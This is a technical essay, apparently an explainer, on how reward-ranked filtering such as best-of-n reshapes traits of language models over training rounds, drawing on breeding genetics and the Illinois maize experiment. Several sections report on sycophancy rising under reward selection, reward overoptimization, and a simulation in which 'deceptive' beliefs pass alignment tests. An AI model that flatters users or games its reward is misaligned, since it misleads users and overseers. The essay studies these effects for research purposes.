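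The sample has to be large enough to reveal weak correlations. According to StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, 47 pairs of measurements are enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it exists). Detecting a correlation of 0.05 requires about 3,100 answers by the same method, or 3,200 by the rule of thumb 8/*r*² in MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes*.

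Subtracting the prompt averages reduces the effective sample by one answer per prompt. With four answers per prompt, the developer needs about 1,050 prompts, or 4,200 answers, and more if the correlation varies from prompt to prompt. A round of RAFT with 16,384 answers is ample for any trait a script can count. Traits that need human labels are more expensive to measure, so a developer might accept missing a correlation of 0.05, which moves a trait by only 0.09 standard deviations at *n* = 16.

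A language model can do the labelling more cheaply, but its errors may correlate with reward. If it tends to label well-written answers as accurate, and the reward model also gives good writing higher scores, the measured covariance will be too high. Checking a few hundred labels by hand, half of them from high-scoring answers, would help expose this.

A developer can also estimate the shift without assuming normal rewards or a linear relationship. OpenAI describes the method for the true objective, but it works for any labelled trait. Suppose the developer has *N* answers to a prompt and wants the average trait value under best-of-*n*, where *n* is no larger than *N*. The answer ranked *i*-th from the bottom by reward is the best in C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) of the C(*N*, *n*) possible groups of *n*, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Its weight in the average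 is therefore C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*).

The four answers about why bread rises had 40, 50, 60 and 90 words, from lowest to highest reward. Under best-of-2 their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the expected length is about 73 words, compared with 60 for an ordinary answer and 90 under best-of-4. A developer can therefore use one set of labelled answers to forecast the effects of several filter strengths before choosing one.

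### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a gap in average reward predicts the direction of change. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

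Next they split the prompts by the direction of this gap and ran best-of-*n* on a separate model without the special instructions. As *n* increased, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

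The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Part of the reward gap could therefore exist because the reward model scores an encouraging style higher. But the gap also predicted the direction of change in answers that a different model wrote without the instructions, so style probably does not explain everything. Best-of-*n* involves no fine-tuning, so this part of the experiment supports the forecast of the selection differential but does not test transmission.

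The 30 to 40 per cent figure is also not enough to determine whether sycophancy would rise or fall across all the prompts. That depends on the size of the gap on each prompt and how often the model initially agrees with the user. A few prompts with large gaps, on which the model agrees about half the time, can outweigh many on which it nearly always corrects the mistake.

### When rare answers reverse the direction

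Strong selection can make a trait less common even when answers with that trait have a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show this with a simple case, which I adapt here to best-of-*n* with invented numbers. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, each with a reward of 1. The other half correct the user. Of these, 95 per cent are clumsy and have a reward of 0, while 5 per cent are excellent and have a reward of 5. The correcting answers average 0.25, so the reward appears to favour agreement.

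At *n* = 4, filtering increases agreement with the user. A group of four rarely contains an excellent correction, and agreeing answers make up 85 per cent of those kept. At *n* = 16, the share falls to 67 per cent. At *n* = 64, most groups contain at least one excellent correction, which always wins, so only 20 per cent of the kept answers agree with the user. The effect of filtering on agreement reverses at *n* = 28, although the model and the reward are the same throughout.

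The reversal happens because the factor *U*^(*n*−1) gives almost all the weight to the highest quantiles as *n* grows. The average reward includes every answer, so it may not reflect what happens at the top. The reversal can also go the other way, with a few flattering answers that score extremely well overtaking many decent corrections.

Best-of-*n* selects by rank, so the size of the rare rewards does not matter if their rank stays the same. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the selection unchanged, and the same is true of any change that preserves the order. The excellent corrections would win as often with a reward of 500 as with 5. Size does matter under reinforcement learning, which weights each response by *e*^(*βr*), so higher rare rewards can cause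 a reversal at a lower *β*.

Theoretical work on proxy measures has found the same weakness in average correlations. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines cases where the gap between a measure and its goal is occasionally very large. In one such case, safely selecting the top 1 per cent required a correlation of 0.99995 between the two. The problem was much milder when the gap was normally distributed.

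The reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) did not produce such extreme values, but the paper shows that moderate errors can also mislead if they are concentrated in certain answers. Suppose the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre answers with lucky errors, and under extreme selection the kept answers end up no more than about one standard deviation better than average. If the errors were unrelated to quality, the kept answers would keep improving on average as selection became stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) more optimistically concludes that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when neither takes extreme values. This disagreement is a reason to inspect the top answers directly.

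At *n* = 16, about 81 per cent of kept answers come from the top tenth of the reward distribution, and at *n* = 64 nearly all do. A developer planning to select that strongly should therefore label extra answers from the top tenth, along with a random sample to estimate the average across all answers. Human preference data can't replace these labels, because Shapira and colleagues prove that judges can prefer agreeing answers in almost every comparison while the reward model trained on their choices gives those answers a lower average reward. This happens when a few large losses outweigh many narrow wins.

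### The most an unlabelled trait can move

Developers cannot label some traits because nobody has thought of them or no reliable test exists. They can still calculate how far such traits could move in the worst case.

Take any yes-or-no trait and suppose that a share 1 − *u* of the model's answers have it. Filtering favours the trait most if those answers have the highest rewards. The kept answer then lacks the trait only if all *n* answers lack it, which happens with probability *u*^*n*. The share without the trait falls from *u* to *u*^*n*, so the trait gains

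*u* − *u*^*n*

This is largest at *u* = *n*^(−1/(*n*−1)), where its derivative, 1 − *nu*^(*n*−1), is zero. Mroueh obtains the same limit as a bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

| Answers per prompt, *n* | Share with the trait before filtering | Share among kept answers | Largest possible shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
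| 4 | 37% | 84% | 47 |
| 8 | 26% | 91% | 65 |
| 16 | 17% | 95% | 78 |
| 64 | 6% | 99% | 92 |

A trait can also fall by the same amount if the answers that have it all score lowest. The limit holds for each prompt, and therefore for the average over prompts, whatever the shape of the reward distribution.

For most traits the limit is far too loose, because it describes a trait that perfectly separates high rewards from low ones. It is more informative for traits known to be rare. If at most 1 per cent of answers have some defect, their share among the kept answers cannot exceed 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 4 per cent at *n* = 4 and 15 per cent at *n* = 16. Developers can therefore limit damage from traits they cannot measure by choosing a smaller *n*, though reward will then improve more slowly.

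The limit covers only the answers that enter the training set, and fine-tuning may still amplify a trait beyond its share there.

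## Following reward, traits and variance over many rounds

Each round of filtering changes the model that the next round samples from, so a developer can't forecast ten rounds by multiplying the forecast for one round by ten. If the new model's answers vary less in reward, the same filter has smaller differences to select on. If a trait's relationship with reward changes, the change in the trait may slow down, stop or reverse.

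### If fine-tuning copied the kept answers exactly

In the simplest case, transmission is perfect, meaning that on every prompt the new model writes each answer exactly as often as it appears among the kept answers. Then *k* rounds of best-of-*n* are equivalent to one round of best-of-*n*^*k*.

Two rounds of filtering with four answers per prompt work like a knockout tournament. In the second round, each answer the model writes is as good as the best of four answers from the base model. Keeping the best of four such answers is therefore like keeping the best of sixteen from the base model.

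Beirami and colleagues treat best-of-*n* as drawing *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, each an answer's reward quantile, and keeping the answer with the largest number.

1. The largest number is below *u* only if all *n* are, which happens with probability *u*^*n*.
2. After exact copying, *u*^*n* is the probability that an ordinary answer from the new model falls below *u*, with quantiles still measured against the base model.
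3. Filtering again gives (*u*^*n*)^*n*, or *u*^(*n*²), and *k* rounds give *u*^(*n*^*k*), which is the distribution for best-of-*n*^*k*.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state this identity in *BOND* and build a training method on it. Because the filter selects only on reward, answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. The exact formula for a trait's shift therefore holds after *k* rounds, with *n*^*k* in place of *n*.

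The table shows three rounds at *n* = 4, assuming that the base model's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first trait, also measured in standard deviations, has a correlation of 0.2 with reward. The second is a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of the base model's answers and always ranks top.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | Mean reward | Reward SD | Shift in correlated trait | Trait variance left | Rare behaviour |
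|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 98% | 3.9% |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 97% | 14.9% |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 97% | 47.4% |

Mean reward rises by 1.03 in the first round, 0.74 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The gains shrink because the answers become more alike in reward. After three rounds, the variance of reward (the square of its standard deviation) is a fifth of its original value.

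The average of the correlated trait shifts less each round, slowing at the same rate as reward, but the trait keeps nearly all its variance because filtering can remove only the 4 per cent that reward explains. If the trait is answer length, with a standard deviation of 60 words, the average answer grows by 28 words while answer lengths still vary almost as much as before. A developer who checks only for a loss of variety would miss the increase.

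The correlation between reward and answer length also becomes harder to detect. It falls from 0.20 in the base model to 0.09 after three rounds, although an extra point of reward still goes with the same number of extra words. By the rule of thumb 8/*r*², detecting the correlation takes about 200 answers in the base model and nearly 1,000 after the third round.

### A rare behaviour that always wins

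The spread of the rare behaviour speeds up. After *k* rounds, its share is 1 − 0.99^(4^*k*). This is the worst-case limit for a trait found in 1 per cent of answers, with *n* replaced by 4^*k*. While the behaviour is rare, each round multiplies its share by almost four. A fourth round would take it from 47.4 to 92.4 per cent.

A rare behaviour, such as a flattering opening line or a formatting trick that the reward model overrates, can spread quickly. Someone who reads 50 answers from the base model has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no example, but after three rounds nearly half of all answers contain one. The behaviour's correlation with reward is a poor warning because its early effect on any average is tiny.

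Its variance also moves the opposite way to that of reward, growing 25-fold over the three rounds before collapsing as the behaviour takes over.

### How close real training comes

The identity gives a benchmark for accumulated selection, but real training can fall far short of it. With exact copying, 15 rounds of best-of-8 would equal one round of best-of-N with N at about 35 trillion. But over a whole RAFT run with eight answers per prompt, the model's average reward rose by less than the first round's selection differential. One likely reason is that each round used only 2,048 prompts, and a model trained on answers to some prompts changes less on others.

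Sessa and colleagues came closer in an experiment on summarising news articles. They repeatedly trained a model to match the best-of-2 or best-of-4 distribution of a recent copy of itself, updating the copy every 1,000 steps. For comparison, they trained other models to match the best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distribution of the original model. Reward levelled off in these single-stage runs, soonest at the smallest *n*, but kept rising in the repeated ones. At the same KL divergence from the original model, both kinds of run reached essentially the same reward quantile.

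That result supports the idea that repeated mild selection follows the same path as a single strong selection, but it does not show that each round covers the full distance. The method also combined fine-tuning on the best answers with a reinforcement-learning term. With fine-tuning alone, which is what reward-ranked filtering uses, the model's reward quantiles lagged behind.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also make the change over many rounds look small and steady. With exact copying and *n* = 4, each model has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 from its predecessor. But the limit on its divergence from the base model grows from 0.64 after one round to 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three, which is more than the sum of the three per-round limits.

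### Why a herd keeps more of its variance

When breeders select animals, the herd's variance also falls, but it soon stops falling. Suppose heritability starts at 0.5 and a breeder keeps the top 20 per cent of both sexes. The selection intensity *i* is 1.40, and the cut-off *x* is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. For a normally distributed trait, the variance among the selected animals is a fraction 1 − *i*(*i* − *x*) of the herd's, or 22 per cent.

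The 78 per cent fall is in the variance of the visible trait, only half of which is genetic. Genetic variance among the parents therefore falls by 0.5 × 78 per cent, to 61 per cent of its starting value. This loss, called the Bulmer effect after the geneticist Michael Bulmer, occurs even if every gene variant stays about as common as before. A selected pony that lacks one variant for height tends to carry others that make up for it, so the parents can carry different variants and still have similar genetic totals.

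Mating then restores part of the variance. Selection of parents reduces the half of the genetic variance that lies between families but leaves intact the half that comes from the reshuffling of genes within them:

*V*(next) = ½ × (1 − 0.78 × *h*²) × *V*(now) + ½ × *V*(start)

Here *V* is the additive genetic variance, and *h*² is the current heritability. With *V*(start) set to 1, the first generation of offspring has a genetic variance of ½ × 0.61 + ½, or 0.80. The variance falls to 0.76 in the second generation and settles at 0.75 in the third. Heritability drops from 0.50 to 0.43, and the response per generation falls by about 20 per cent and then stays constant.

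This calculation assumes a very large herd and infinitely many genes. With a limited number of genes, every animal eventually carries the favoured variants, and variance falls further. But the difference from exact copying is large over the first few generations. The copied model has no equivalent of the second half of the equation, so its reward variance drops to 49, 30 and then 20 per cent of the original and keeps falling.

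### Two theories of model loops

Whether a real training loop behaves more like the herd or the exact copy is disputed, and two papers assume opposite answers.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which the model trains only on selected samples of its own output. Their filter is softer than best-of-*n* because a user picks one of *K* samples at random, with probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is the sample's reward. The new model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly.

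They prove that the average of *e*^*r* rises in every round by at least

(*K* − 1)/*K* × Var(*e*^*r*) / max(*e*^*r*)

Suppose half of a model's answers have an *e*^*r* of 1 and half have an *e*^*r* of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so with *K* = 4 the average must rise by at least 0.75 × 1/3, or 0.25. It actually rises by 0.39, because users pick the better kind 69 per cent of the time. The better kind is now in the majority, so the variance falls to 0.85 and the guaranteed gain in the next round is smaller. The average cannot exceed the maximum, so the gains must shrink towards zero, and the variance of reward must shrink with them.

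According to a second theorem, if the base model has some chance of writing an answer with the maximum reward, the trained model converges to the base model's distribution over maximum-reward answers. An unmeasured trait therefore ends at its average among those answers. If a third of them contain a hedge, so will a third of the final model's answers. The final model's answers all have the same reward, but they still vary in any trait that varied among the base model's maximum-reward answers.

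The proof requires rewards to have an upper bound. In the limit of large *K*, each round multiplies an answer's probability by *e*^*r* and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards were normally distributed, and so had no upper bound, this would raise their mean by the same amount each round and leave their variance unchanged. Best-of-*n* with exact copying reduces the variance even without an upper bound, because it selects by rank.

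Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward did not favour any class by design, yet the class proportions became steadily more uneven. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, which was enough to create a correlated response. (The proportions stayed roughly even when the researchers mixed real images into each round.)

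Yoon and colleagues instead assume that every round adds fresh variance. In their theory, the variance of the selected samples becomes the genetic variance of the next round, and a constant environmental variance *σ*(E)² is added on top:

*σ*²(next) = *c*₂ × *σ*²(now) + *σ*(E)²

The constant *c*₂ is the share of variance that remains after selection. Since it is less than 1, the total variance settles at *σ*(E)²/(1 − *c*₂), where the variance added each round equals the variance selection removes. The mean then moves by the same amount every round, *c*₁*c*₂*σ*(E)/√(1 − *c*₂), where *c*₁ is the selection intensity. If *σ*(E) is zero, both the variance and the movement shrink toward zero.

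They compared this theory with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. In each of six rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on images from the previous round. Selection came from the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt, rather than from filtering the images. The trait was the amount of fine detail, measured from each image's frequency spectrum. At a guidance scale of 7.5, detail increased round after round, while at 1.0 the images became blurrier. The researchers modelled 7.5 as keeping the 5 per cent of images with the most detail, and 1.0 as keeping a band of about 30 per cent near the bottom. At 2.5, which they modelled as a mild preference for detail, the images changed much less.

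The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones over the six rounds, but this is weak evidence for the theory. The paper gives no statistic for the fit, and the cut-offs represent guidance scales, which do not discard images. The simulation also set the environmental standard deviation at 0.25, more than four times the initial genetic one of 0.056, so fresh variance dominated from the start. The appendix lists the cut-offs in the opposite order to the guidance scales, which could mislead anyone repeating the simulation.

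The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about fine-tuning. If the new model reproduces only the variance in the kept answers, reward variance shrinks over the rounds. If fine-tuning or sampling adds new differences in reward each round, selection can continue for as long as the reward can still rise.

Suppose *n* = 4 and each round adds just enough fresh variance to keep the standard deviation of reward at 1. By the formula of Yoon and colleagues, mean reward then rises by 0.51 every round. After three rounds it has risen by 1.52, compared with 2.34 under exact copying, but it overtakes exact copying in the tenth round. The correlated trait would move by 0.10 standard deviations per round without slowing, provided the fresh variance preserves its correlation with reward. If new long answers score no higher than short ones, length will stop growing even while reward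 continues to rise.

A developer can check which case applies by drawing 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts before and after a round. From the old answers, the developer can calculate the standard deviation that best-of-4 selection should leave, which is 0.70 in the example. If the standard deviation of the new model's unfiltered answers is close to that value, fine-tuning has added little variance; if it is close to 1, most of the lost variance has come back. Some of the added variance may be mistakes, so more is not always better.

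### Random drift

Traits can also change by chance, because each round trains on a limited number of answers. Suppose length has no correlation with reward and a standard deviation of 60 words. The average length of 2,048 kept answers will typically differ from the model's true average by 60/√2,048, or 1.3 words. If each model copies its training set, these errors accumulate as a random walk, typically reaching about 4 words after ten rounds. With 100 kept answers, the typical error is 6 words in a single round.

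Selection outweighs drift unless the trait's correlation with reward is very weak. At *n* = 4 with 2,048 kept answers, the expected shift in one round exceeds the typical random error once the correlation passes about 0.02. Repeating a run with new random seeds also helps distinguish the two, because selection shifts a trait in the same direction each time, while drift can shift it in either direction.

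Rare traits are the most likely to be lost by chance. If one answer in 2,048 uses a certain idiom, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the kept answers contains it. Yoon and colleagues compare such losses to the Wright–Fisher model, in which geneticists form each generation by drawing at random, with replacement, from the last. Without mutation, a lost gene variant never returns, and every variant eventually either disappears or takes over. This is slow for all but the rarest variants: one with a 1 per cent share among 2,048 individuals takes about 230 generations on average to disappear or take over. The comparison probably overstates permanent losses, because a language model may keep some ability to produce an idiom that was missing from one round's training set.

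Repeated training can lose traits more systematically too. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse linear regression models that learn from their predecessors' predictions, without selection. Each model has more features than data points, so its training data cannot determine every weight. The fitted weights are the smallest that match the data, so anything the data do not determine shrinks towards zero.

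Real patterns fade more slowly the more strongly they show up in the data. With twice as many features as data points, a feature direction with 25 times the usual variance keeps about 96 per cent of its weight in each fit and 68 per cent after ten fits. A direction with ordinary variance keeps half its weight in each fit and 0.1 per cent after ten. Noise also fades, so prediction error can fall for a few rounds before the loss of signal raises it again.

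This result applies more directly to loops that restart from the same model each round than to loops that continue training. In the regression setting, a model that started with its predecessor's weights would already match its predecessor's predictions, so training would not change it.

### A simulation with selection and drift together

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection over many generations in a population of simulated models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, good or bad for the world, and a signal that an alignment test can detect. Models with higher test scores leave more copies. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative, so the term does not imply intent.

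The correlation between signal and value mattered most. With no correlation, the average true value ended at −0.03 and 35 per cent of beliefs were deceptive, up from an expected 25 per cent at the start. With perfect correlation, the average true value reached 0.40 and no beliefs were deceptive. The final test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 in all cases, so it could not be used to distinguish these outcomes.

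Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed its final state. The share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 per cent at every selection strength tested. Children were exact copies of their parents, so selection could only choose among the combinations already present. Eicher attributes most of the change to drift and initial conditions. When random mutation supplied new beliefs, strong selection raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. This agrees with the role of fresh variance in Yoon and colleagues' theory.

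In another version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10 per cent came from the deceptive cluster, 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The starting share of deceptive beliefs was above 10 per cent, because the neutral cluster was centred near zero on both measures and so also contained some beliefs with positive signals and negative values. Selection and drift therefore explain only part of the difference between 10 and 32 per cent. The simulation also selects whole models instead of answers, so we can't use its numbers to predict what a filtering loop will do.

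### When the starting correlation stops holding

Eicher holds the relationship between signal and value constant in most of the simulations. In a real loop, that relationship can change as the model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with these, and scored the results with the large one. As selection became stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed

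*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted for each small reward model. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. With exact copying, best-of-1,000 corresponds to about five rounds at *n* = 4, and best-of-60,000 to about eight.

Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. The true score is then 0.64 after one round, 0.90 after two, 0.99 after three and 1.00 after four. It falls to 0.95 in the fifth round and 0.65 by the eighth, a decline that a forecast based on the first two rounds would have missed. The reward used for selection can keep rising through all eight rounds.

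If the model copies the selected answers exactly, a fall in the true score means that its covariance with the filter's weights has become negative in that round's answers. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise in the reward cannot cause this, because it only slows the rise in quality. They think the main cause of the decline is that the reward model learned patterns that fail outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data, but the reward model may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

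Any unmeasured trait can reverse direction in the same way, so a covariance estimated from the base model's answers may have the wrong sign several rounds later. Larger reward models and more preference data made the decline less severe. The decline did not start sooner in a larger language model, as versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the pattern also appears when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites work showing that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*. The decline cannot be inevitable for every kind of reward error, given the result for independent normal noise.

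Retraining the reward model on the current model's answers can renew the correlation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning, again using a large reward model in place of people. Before each round, the researchers collected new preferences on the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the large reward model's scores narrowed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some decline remained at high divergence.

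The true score also depended on which model each round started from, even though both versions sampled their preference data in the same way. When every round restarted from the original model, the true score improved each time. When each round continued from the previous model, training went too far in the second round and never recovered, and the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. These experiments used PPO, which moved the models much further than a few rounds of filtering would. But a filtering loop that continues from its latest model could have the same problem, because even a better reward model can select only from the answers that the latest model still writes.

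## Recognising a plateau and finding its cause

A reward curve can flatten because the model no longer produces better answers to select, because scores have reached the top of their scale, because another filter is discarding the answers with the highest rewards, or because the reward model doesn't score good answers above bad ones. Each cause needs a different remedy. Sampling more answers won't help if the reward model can't rank them. If all the answers are equally good, even a better reward model will have no better ones to pick out.

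Breeders call this flat stage a plateau. The longest record of how plateaus form comes from a maize experiment at the University of Illinois.

### The Illinois maize experiment

In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins analysed 163 ears of Burr's White maize to see whether breeding could change the composition of the kernels. He founded a high-protein and a high-oil line from the 24 ears richest in each, and a low-protein and a low-oil line from the 12 poorest. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the next 100-plus generations, in which breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about one in five.

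*Illinois chemical strains*, an early note from the university's agronomy department, reports that by 1947 average oil content had gone from 4.7 per cent to 13.5 per cent in the high line and 0.8 per cent in the low line. Protein had gone from 10.9 per cent to 19.2 per cent in the high line and 5.1 per cent in the low line. The note also shows how noise can look like a plateau. The high-protein line averaged 19.9 per cent in 1940, 17.6 per cent in 1945 and 19.2 per cent in 1947. Those years alone suggest that progress had stopped, but the line later passed 26 per cent.

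In 1948, after 48 generations, the breeders took seed from each line and began selecting in the opposite direction to find out whether any genetic variation remained. All four reversed lines eventually responded. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that the reversed high-protein line fell almost to the level of the low-protein line within 31 generations. After seven generations of reversed selection in the high-oil line, the breeders began selecting part of it for high oil again, and its oil content rose.

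The original low lines made no progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had too little oil for the chemists' method to detect, and seed from both lines germinated poorly. Hill presumes that the low-protein line had reached the minimum a seed needs to be viable. The high lines kept rising, reaching 22.4 per cent oil and 26.9 per cent protein by about generation 100.

By 1929 the standard deviation among ears had grown in the high lines and shrunk in the low ones, and a researcher named Winter concluded that the low lines were approaching a limit. Later figures show the same difference. Between generations 59 and 88, realised heritability was 0.08 in both oil lines. The high line gained about 0.16 percentage points of oil per generation, which implies a selection differential of about 2 points. The low line lost about 0.01 points per generation, which implies a differential of about 0.1.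 The second estimate is rough, because a change that small could be chance. But it suggests that the low line stalled because its best ears hardly differed from the average, rather than because its heritability was lower.

Even the high lines may have levelled off since. Heller finds no upward trend in the high-protein line's yearly averages from 1978 to 2017. Dudley reports that when breeders grew stored seed side by side, protein rose between generations 67 and 99, though much of that rise could have come early. The variation among ears has not shrunk, and the variance in 2013 was the third largest in the line's history. Breeders started two new reversed lines from generation 100, and protein fell in both. One may have received stray pollen from the older reversed line, but the other averaged 24.8 per cent protein in 2015, compared with 26.8 per cent in the high line that year.

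Reversing selection in the low-protein line at generation 48 raised protein, but a second attempt, after about 90 generations, produced no increase in 16 generations. Protein then jumped in a single year, which Heller attributes to a seed mix-up or stray pollen. When he regrew the line from seed saved before the jump, protein stayed low. The low-protein line therefore reached its plateau with little or no usable variation, unlike the high-protein line, which still had plenty.

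### When the best candidates leave no offspring

Genetic variation can also remain in a population while something prevents the breeder from using it. In *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015) selected maize for early or late flowering over 16 generations. The early families kept flowering earlier, but most of the late families stopped responding after seven generations. Genetic differences still explained 37 to 56 per cent of the variation in flowering time in the stalled families' most variable generations, though much less in typical ones.

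The latest-flowering plants set too little seed to become parents, so their poor fertility counteracted the breeders' selection for lateness. One family did keep getting later, until it flowered too late in the season to produce viable seed and died out.

The same conflict can arise in a training pipeline. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to thorough answers, but a later step discards any answer that reaches the length limit. The highest-scoring answers then never enter the training set. A developer can detect this by calculating the selection differential twice, once for the answers selected by reward and once for those that pass every filter. If the first is large and the second is close to zero, the later filters are cancelling the selection.

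### Robertson's limit

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection can go before a small population runs out of variation. His result uses the effective population size, *N*(e), which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. *N*(e) is usually smaller than the number of parents because some parents leave more descendants than others. By generation 17, for example, each Illinois line traced back to a single founding ear.

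According to Hill, the total response from the starting variation should be about 2*N*(e) times the response in an early generation. A short calculation gives the rule:

1. In each generation, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*(e)) of the additive genetic variance.
2. If the breeder selects equally strongly each time and the total variance barely changes, the response is proportional to the genetic variance. It therefore shrinks by the same fraction.
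3. The responses form a series *R*₁ × (1 + *q* + *q*² + …), where *R*₁ is the first response and *q* = 1 − 1/(2*N*(e)). The sum is *R*₁/(1 − *q*), or 2*N*(e) × *R*₁.

With an *N*(e) of 20 and a first response of 0.2 points, the total response is 8 points, half of it in about the first 28 generations. The rule assumes many genes with small effects, so that selection itself uses up little variance. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* adds that the rule holds only if few gene variants become fixed (carried by every animal), and calls predictions of when a limit will arrive "hazardous".

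The high-oil line went well past its predicted limit. Dudley gives inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 by generation 70, so chance should have removed more than 80 per cent of the starting variance, which implies an *N*(e) of at most about 22. Oil initially rose by 0.22 points per generation, so the limit under Robertson's rule is a total gain of about 10 points, but the line gained nearly 18.

Dudley thinks the main reason is that many favourable gene variants were rare at the start, with an estimated average frequency of 20 per cent for oil. A variant's contribution to variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its frequency. That contribution grows by 56 per cent as *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so selection can increase usable variance before reducing it. Interactions between genes may have had a similar effect, and Hill cites an analysis concluding that new mutations must also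 have contributed.

The environment mattered too. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's response rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points per generation, presumably because the extra nitrogen let genetic differences show. Similarly, if a model's answers all score alike on easy prompts, harder prompts might produce answers whose scores differ.

### Effective population size in a training loop

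The nearest counterpart of *N*(e) is the number of distinct answers in a round's training set. Discarded answers do not count, because the model is not trained on them, and a group of near-duplicates counts as roughly one answer. The number of weights is irrelevant to this kind of loss. The number of models is also irrelevant, because the variation is among the answers a single model writes.

Even this counterpart does not give a useful limit, because selection on reward uses up variance far faster than chance does. An answer has one parent, so chance would remove about 1/*N* of the variance per round instead of 1/(2*N*), and the total response would be *N* times the first round's. With the 2,048 kept answers in RAFT, the limit would be more than two thousand times the first round's gain, yet the reward settled within 18 rounds. With exact copying, one round of best-of-4 halves the variance,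 however many prompts the developer uses.

A developer can still use the series from Robertson's calculation to estimate how much more reward will rise. Suppose the last three rounds raised reward by 0.40, 0.28 and 0.20, each gain about 0.7 times the one before. If that ratio holds, all future rounds together will add 0.20 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.47. The ratio may change, so the estimate needs updating after each round.

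*Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* notes that picking only a few extreme individuals increases the short-term response but reduces the long-term one. The same trade-off may apply to reward-ranked filtering. With 16 answers per prompt, keeping the best four instead of the best one lowers the selection intensity from 1.77 to 1.20, but puts four times as many answers in the training set. The developer would have to test whether the model then improves for more rounds.

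### Plateaus in language models

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers and train on those they judged correct. Their main measure was the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, which is the selection differential for correctness. This difference fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of every size.

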